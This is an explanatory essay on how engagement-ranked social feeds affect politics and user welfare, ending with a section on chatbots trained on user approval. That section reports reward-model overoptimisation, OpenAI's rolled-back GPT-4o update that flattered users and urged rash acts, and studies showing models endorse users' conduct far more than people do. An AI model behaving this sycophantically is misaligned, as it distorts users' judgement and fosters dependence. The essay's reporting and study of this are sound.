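The best evidence on whether a ranked feed changes people's politics comes from a collaboration between Meta and university researchers during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, and compared them with users who kept the normal ranked feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

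People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active. Guess and colleagues report that these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. So ranking seems to have increased incivility on Facebook while reducing the share of unreliable material on both platforms. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

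Related experiments also found little effect on attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users in which cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. Another experiment removed reshared posts, which are closer to what MSI had rewarded, and also found no detectable change in opinions, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* The project's newest paper, published in July 2026, found that most users rarely saw sources that repeatedly post falsehoods and that removing those sources didn't measurably change beliefs. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) warns that technology companies may use that result to clear themselves.

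None of these experiments tests the 2018 formula. By the time the chronological-feed study began, Facebook had already limited downstream MSI for civic and health posts, and it was reducing the angry reaction's weight to zero at about the same time. The study therefore compared the chronological feed with a partly repaired ranked feed.

A more basic limitation is that the experiments changed what some people saw but not what everybody else wrote. If a Polish party writes angry posts because the ranked feed rewards them, a user with a chronological feed still gets those posts, only in a different order. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter, makes this point about the Facebook experiment. The parties complained about this kind of effect, and testing it would require changing the ranking for whole countries and watching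 what parties post.

Small effects could also build up. Cunningham (2023) calculates that changing the feed for about six weeks moved affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1. An effect of 0.03 that repeated every six weeks and never faded would add up to 1.1 in under five years. Nobody has shown that effects accumulate like this, and Cunningham has other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much to polarisation, but he argues that the experiments were too small to settle the question.

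A later experiment on X did change how polarised participants felt. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. They targeted one kind of post, whereas a switch to chronological order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Like the Facebook experiments, this one can't show how long such effects last across a whole country.

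### Emergency measures during the study

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its feed around the election, which the 2023 paper didn't report. Some of these changes reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news, so the ranked feed in the study may have shown less of it than usual. Using other data from Meta, the 2024 paper estimates that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

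Guess and colleagues had found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or 59.1 if the chronological feed's share is set to 100. If the emergency measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the study, it would have been $59.1/0.76 \approx 78$ without them, which is 22% below the chronological feed. This rough correction removes about half of the difference between the feeds. The true correction could be smaller, since the measures didn't cover the whole study, or larger if misinformation surged around the election. Bagchi and colleagues also used a different definition of untrustworthy content.

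The original paper acknowledged that another ranking system might have given different results, and the researchers replied to the criticism in a letter published alongside it in *Science*. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) argues that the public should know more about them. The exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes remain unknown outside the company.

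Facebook and its critics also disagree about why it ended the measures. In its 2021 memo, the company calls them blunt tools that also suppressed plenty of ordinary content, and says it withdrew them when conditions returned to normal. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who say the company withdrew them for the sake of growth.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child, which led to anxiety, distress about her body and suicidal thoughts. The jury decided that both companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and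 30% to YouTube. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled before the trial.

The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within a week (AP, 2026). Meta says teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app, and YouTube argues it is a streaming platform rather than social media. More than 1,500 similar cases were pending at the time of the verdict.

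The verdict provides little evidence about ranking by MSI. American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and endless feeds. A finding of negligent design is also a legal judgement about two companies' conduct and one person's injuries, so it doesn't establish scientifically what ranking does to users in general. An average effect near zero among adults in 2020 wouldn't rule out serious harm to one child.

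## Twitter's ranking and the gap between what users do and what they say they want

In 2018 Facebook changed which actions earned points, but it still inferred what people wanted from what they did. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, also ranked tweets this way. In April 2023 its algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 researchers asked several hundred users whether they wanted to see the tweets the algorithm picked for them. The users valued the political tweets it picked less than those they would have seen in chronological order.

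### When a click shows what a person wants

A platform that ranks by engagement assumes that users wanted to see the items they engaged with. This is often reasonable. If someone with a leaking tap watches a ten-minute repair video to the end and saves it, that is probably better evidence that she wanted to see it than a survey answer would be. But the inference is safe only if she could have picked something else just as easily, and if she picked the video for reasons she would still accept afterwards.

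In a feed, the order of the items affects what people pick. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the MusicLab experiment, which asked people to evaluate songs by unknown artists, listed in order of earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead kept gaining, and different songs became popular in identical copies of the experiment. A song's quality, measured in a control condition, was a poor guide to its popularity.

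People also click on impulse. Lerman argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn them best. Lerman bases this argument on psychology and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### Two selves in one user

A guest who empties a bowl of crisps may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl out of reach. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn this into a model of a person scrolling through a feed. An impulsive self and a reflective self share control, and the model counts only the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. It has four quantities:

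| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\bar v$ | Average value of an item to the reflective self |
| $W$ | Value of what the user would otherwise do in the same time |
| $q$ | Chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| $p$ | Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self ("moreishness") |

If an item hooks the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking about it. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self wants more, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item, for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Once it has had enough, the user may still be unable to leave. She stays until an item fails to hook her, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of these costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. The expected length of a session $T$ and its net value $S$ are

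$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected net value is negative. In the following invented example, $W$ is 1.

| Feed | $\bar v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
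| Better items | 2.075 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8.6 |
| More moreish items | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Still more moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more again | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Making the items either better or more moreish lengthens the session from five items to eight. Better items raise the session's value to 8.6, while more moreish ones cut it to 2, and a company that sees only session lengths can't tell which has happened. If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a platform heavily and then delete their accounts.

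Moreishness isn't always harmful, because gripping items may also be more worthwhile. Suppose that $\bar v = 2 + 0.8p$. The value of a session then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at $p = 0.5$, when the session is six items long. A company that maximises engagement would lengthen sessions to about 13.6 items, where the net value has fallen to zero.

Without an impulsive self, $p$ is zero and longer sessions usually mean happier users, though Kleinberg and colleagues point out exceptions. If a company replaces items worth 2 with items worth 1.3 that people take twice as long to tire of, the session doubles to ten items but its value drops from 5 to 3.

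The company in this model wants only to make its users happy. A charity that built a browser add-on to reorder the feed would face the same problem if it had only engagement data, so changing the owner or business model wouldn't be enough to solve it. The model assumes that people correctly foresee how badly they will be hooked. Someone who underestimates $p$ may keep opening an app that makes her worse off, and the company wouldn't see a sudden exit to warn it.

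### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), tests how far engagement departs from what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from the person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which timeline each came from.

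The date-ordered timeline matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so a simple count of angry tweets wouldn't isolate the algorithm's effect. This table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the date-ordered one, in standard deviations:

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
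| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

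If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a random tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than a random one from the date-ordered timeline about 63% of the time. Readers would prefer the algorithm's tweet about 52% of the time overall, but only 45% of the time among political tweets. The algorithm's tweets made readers feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions the survey covered. Milli and colleagues had expected these tweets to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that a platform keeps users by pleasing them.

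Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, so the results don't show that it ignores what people want in general. The problem is specific to political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm led people to spend more time on the site than date order did, so for political tweets, users' behaviour conflicts with their stated preferences.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, whereas an ordinary user scrolls past most tweets. Readers' judgements of a tweet's tone may reflect their own politics, but the results were broadly the same when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets.

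### Ranking by what users say

The researchers then simulated a third timeline from the same tweets. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets per user as 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection.

The simulated timeline also showed people political tweets that were more agreeable to them. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's timeline. Compared with Twitter's timeline, the simulated one did not improve readers' opinions of the two sides by a statistically significant amount.

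This tradeoff may be avoidable. The algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets for engagement, so courteous tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties by putting the less hostile tweet first, hostility to out-groups fell sharply without the extra exposure to the reader's own side. But users had expressed no preference between the tied tweets, so this rule adds the designer's judgement about which tweets are good for people.

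Reflection also doesn't always weaken people's preference for their own group. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study that defined groups by race or religion, in which ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group and ranking by stated preference showed them less. With political groups on Twitter, ranking by stated preference instead showed people more of their own group.

A survey answer is also a proxy. It records what someone says about one post in reply to one question, and a person may claim to want long articles on foreign policy partly because saying so is flattering. People also tire of answering questions, and Milli and colleagues can't rule out that this affected the ratings. The answers might become less informative if writers learned to produce posts that people feel they ought to approve of.

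Surveys also cover few of the posts people see. In one experiment, users of X viewed an average of 158 posts a day, so one survey question a week would cover about one post in 1,100. A platform would have to predict the answers for the rest, largely from behaviour.

### Experiments that changed the feed

The audit measured how people felt immediately after each tweet, which may differ from how they feel a month later. Several experiments have since changed people's real feeds. Piccardi and colleagues reranked feeds on X in a study that *Science* published in 2025, and their preprint describes two separate trials. Their language model flagged any political post that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Before any reranking, flagged posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

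After three days of normal use, a browser extension altered participants' feeds for a week. In the trial with 727 people, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for the treatment group, who were then 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those with an unchanged feed. In the trial with 529 people, it inserted extra flagged posts that matched the reader's politics, and warmth fell by 2.5 degrees. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Anger during use fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first trial and rose by about 5 in the second, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

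Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people to a normal feed or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. The others added reliable news, inserted posts that defy party stereotypes, or replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value.

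Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees, about as much as that gap grows in the United States in two and a half years. The added news and the ranking that also moved down outrage had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. The study had ten main outcomes, so one false positive would not be surprising, but the estimated effect was a reduction for all five alternatives. Effects across a whole platform could be larger, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other people posted.

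X's own algorithm had a different kind of effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some participants had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. The effects are again in standard deviations:

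| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so the algorithm still influenced their chronological feeds.

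This could explain why Facebook's 2020 experiment with a chronological feed found no effect on attitudes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) had already suggested that an algorithm might shape whom people follow, and that a temporary change to the feed might not undo this. The evidence from X is good but incomplete. Only about 1,200 participants had started with the chronological feed. They had chosen it over the default, so they may have differed from other users in ways the survey missed.

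On Bluesky, outside researchers can build the ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment with 2,000 users over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They received a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The diversified feed demoted people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

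The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed had less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The engagement feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not apply to a more politically mixed platform.

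### Where the results conflict

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, as in the Facebook experiment, but Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues found small effects. The most likely reason for the difference is again that the extensions targeted particular posts, whereas switching feeds changes many things at once. Either result is compatible with the audit's finding that tweets worsened opinions of the other side, because a reaction to a single tweet may fade within the hour.

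The evidence on engagement is mixed too. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. X's normal ranking evidently doesn't maximize time on the site, so a less divisive feed need not reduce it. The effect may also depend on when researchers measure it. In simulations, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed increases engagement in about a third of months.

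Whether people like the alternative feeds is less clear. Bluesky users enjoyed the diversified feed, but participants in the five-way test reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the feeds that added news or posts that defied stereotypes. Both showed people material from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow, and news can be unpleasant to read. Adding news was also one of the two most effective alternatives against polarisation, so a feed can improve relations between parties even when its readers like it less. The extra time on X doesn't show whether people liked the feeds, because in the two-selves model a longer session may be better or worse for the user.

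### Signals other than engagement

One remedy is to add signals that depend less on impulse, such as survey answers, "see less often" buttons and ratings of a post's content. The language-model ratings in the field experiments cover every post, whereas users answer few surveys. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that people rarely use the existing buttons and that using them often has little effect.

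Researchers have also proposed ways to get more from the few answers users give. One method that Milli and colleagues describe counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they value. Another measures when people return to a platform, which makes sense in the two-selves model because the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of an invented feed, the value of the alternative, $W$, varies from day to day. With the original feed, the user opens the app whenever $W$ is below 2. With $p$ at 0.8, she opens it only when $W$ is below 1.11, because being hooked means giving up more on days when she has something better to do. Her sessions are nearly twice as long, but she comes on fewer days. A company that tracked both session length and return visits would have a warning well before she quit. The signal is slow, though,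 and the company couldn't easily use it to identify which post was responsible.

### Requests in plain language

Users could also tell the feed what they want. CTRL-Rec lets a person type a request, such as one for respectful posts from a different political perspective, and adds it to the usual weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r).$$

Here $f_k$ is the usual prediction of how user $u$ will engage with item $i$, and $v$ estimates how well the item satisfies the request $r$. Whoever sets the weight $w_{\text{control}}$ decides how much the request counts. For the library member who borrows thrillers but says she would like to read more history, a thriller might score 0.6 on engagement and 0.1 on her request, and a history book 0.3 and 0.9. If $w_{\text{control}}$ is 0.2, the thriller ranks higher, by 0.62 to 0.48. If it is 0.5, the history book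 ranks higher, by 0.75 to 0.65.

Using a language model to score every item against every request would be far too slow for a platform with billions of items, so the researchers had one score films against simulated requests, 220,000 examples in all, and trained a smaller system to predict its scores. The smaller system represents each request and item as a list of numbers, so it can compare them quickly and search the whole collection rather than just reorder a few items. The score $v$ is another proxy, since it is still a language model's guess about what the user meant.

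Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, tried the system for eight minutes and ordinary filters for another eight. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with typed requests and 4.4 with filters alone, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They had already seen 5% of the films the system recommended, compared with 15% for the filters. They marked 16% of the system's films as interesting, compared with 14% for the filters, a difference that could easily be chance.

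These results are promising, but the study was very small, and some participants were personal contacts of the researchers. The claim that requests don't reduce engagement is especially weak, since nineteen people are too few to detect a modest drop. People also expect to state a preference when they choose a film, but someone who opens a feed while waiting for a bus may not want to write instructions. A request typed in January may no longer describe what the user wants in March.

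### Training the feed by withholding clicks

People can already influence a feed by refusing to engage with things they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this requires of them. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self determines how long they stay with it. The algorithm learns from whether people start items and picks whatever it expects to hold them longest.

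Take a user who wants calm music while she works, although songs by her favourite singer hold her attention for longer. If the singer's songs keep her listening for 12 minutes and calm music for 4, the algorithm prefers calm music only when

$$f \times 12 < 4,$$

where $f$ is the share of the singer's songs that she agrees to start. She has to refuse more than two thirds of them, including some she would have enjoyed. Other listeners who really do want the singer make it harder for the algorithm to recognise her as different.

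The refusals benefit her only later. Suppose, as a simplification, that a tempting song is worth 1 point to her and a calm one 2, and that she must refuse five songs before the recommendations change. She gives up 5 points and then gains 1 extra point per song, so she breaks even after ten songs. If she looks only eight songs ahead, she'll keep listening to the singer. Shirali proves that each type of user in his model has a threshold for how far ahead they must look. Users who look further than that can steer the algorithm, while the others end up with whatever serves its objective.

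A small, deliberate signal reduces this burden. Suppose she could listen to each tempting song and then press a button to say she doesn't want more, losing 0.2 points to the effort of each press. With five presses she would lose 1 point instead of 5, and she would break even after six songs. This only works if the button has an effect, and existing controls often don't have one.

Shirali's results are theoretical, but he cites two empirical studies in which people adjust their behaviour to influence their recommendations. If many users do this, the platform has to work out whether someone skipped a post because they disliked it or because they liked it too much. The method is also hardest for people who struggle most to stop scrolling, since they have to resist tempting posts before the feed will show them fewer.

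## Chatbots trained on users' approval

When someone presses the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply, the company can use that rating to change how the chatbot answers everybody, whereas skipping a song changes what plays next in only one feed. In April 2025 OpenAI added such ratings to the training of a model in ChatGPT. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw the new version because it flattered people and encouraged rash decisions.

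### From ratings to a trained chatbot

A company starts with a language model that has learned from a huge amount of text, and trains it further on examples of good replies. People then judge the model's replies. Usually a paid annotator sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one.

Nobody could judge every reply that training produces, so the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the judgements. It gives each reply a score $r$. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

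$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Two replies with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a reply that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance. In the next step, *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. A common method maximises the average reward minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the probabilities of different replies have moved from those of the starting model. The best solution multiplies the starting odds of reply A against reply B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\lambda}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two replies.

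Suppose a woman missed her sister's birthday after a quarrel and asks whether she was right to stay away. Reply A says she was, and reply B suggests calling her sister. The starting model gives each reply half the time, and 60% of raters prefer A, so $e^{r_A-r_B} = 1.5$.

| Penalty λ | Odds of A against B after training | Share of replies that take her side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
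| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, raters who were split 60 to 40 produce a chatbot that tells almost everyone they were right.

The reward model's score is a proxy for people's judgements, and the judgements are a proxy for whether the reply helped. Researchers have measured the gap between score and judgements more precisely than the gap between judgements and helpfulness, because they can measure the first without human raters.

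### When a higher reward means a worse reply

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. When they optimised replies for a small model's score, that score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

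They did this with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method called *best-of-n*, in which the chatbot writes $n$ replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n produces a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold scores follow these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

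Here $\alpha$ is roughly how much the early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ is how much the reward model's errors hurt later. Setting the slope of the first formula to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, best-of-n gives:

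| Replies to choose from | Divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 replies, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on extremal Goodhart, because optimisation leads to replies unlike any the reward model has learned from. If longer answers were better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. Bell-curve noise, like that in the model of teachers' scores, wouldn't cause the fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty on divergence had only the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

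Some developers now skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with this method when GPT-4 judged the answers. Correcting for their length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

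$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible replies, $K$ is the divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of replies that are relevant to a given question. The logarithm appears because choosing the best of many random draws from a bell curve brings only slowly growing gains. Raising $pM$ from a thousand to a million raises the limit set by the data by just under 40%. Allowing much more divergence than the data support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

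The judge in those experiments was again a reward model. If it gives flattery high scores, flattery counts as quality, and more data from the same judge will make the chatbot better at flattery. Gao and colleagues name this second gap, between the judge's scores and what people want, as the main limitation of their study, since human raters may choose replies that only appear to be what they wanted.

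### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also brought fresher data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and flattery.

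Changing the weights of the reward signals can make training favor flattery even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.725 to 0.675. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights.

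The company checked the update in several ways before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

None of the experts explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

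The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

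The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI compares models in such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". The first two measure the same kind of approval that the new training had rewarded, so they had the same flaw. OpenAI doesn't say which usage patterns it considers or how much they count. If they include how often people come back, the flattering model may have scored better on those too.

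In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. In its second account, it said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when the user trial looked good, and it promised to add tests for sycophancy to the launch process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates.

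These are OpenAI's early explanations of its own mistake. Neither describes a test in which the company removed the thumbs signal but kept the other changes, so it's uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

GPT-4o was already inclined to side with users before that update, and so were its competitors. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models thousands of questions and statements about personal conduct. They then calculated how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, as a share of the replies that took a clear position:

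| What the models received | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts | No comparison | 47% |

According to the article, the models endorsed users "49% more often" than people did. That seems to understate the result, since the gaps in the article's charts are in percentage points. The Decoder reports that on the requests for advice, the models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human figure.

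The comparison has weaknesses. The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned, so any disagreement with Reddit counts as sycophancy. The models also had to give a one-word verdict on these posts, so they couldn't qualify their answers. For the requests for advice, only 885 of a typical model's 3,027 replies took a clear enough position to count. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other human judges for the Reddit posts and when they included the less explicit replies.

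In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the models, which include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several that anyone can download. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the percentages may not hold for chatbots released in 2026. They tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so restoring the earlier version didn't remove sycophancy from ChatGPT.

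### What flattering replies do to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

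This table shows how the people with the supportive reply differed from those with the critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
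| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason for the difference.

In the second study, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the adviser less when told it was an AI, but the replies affected their judgement about equally in both cases. Telling users that a reply is AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to protect them much. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in the second study its effects were stronger on those who considered their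 adviser objective.

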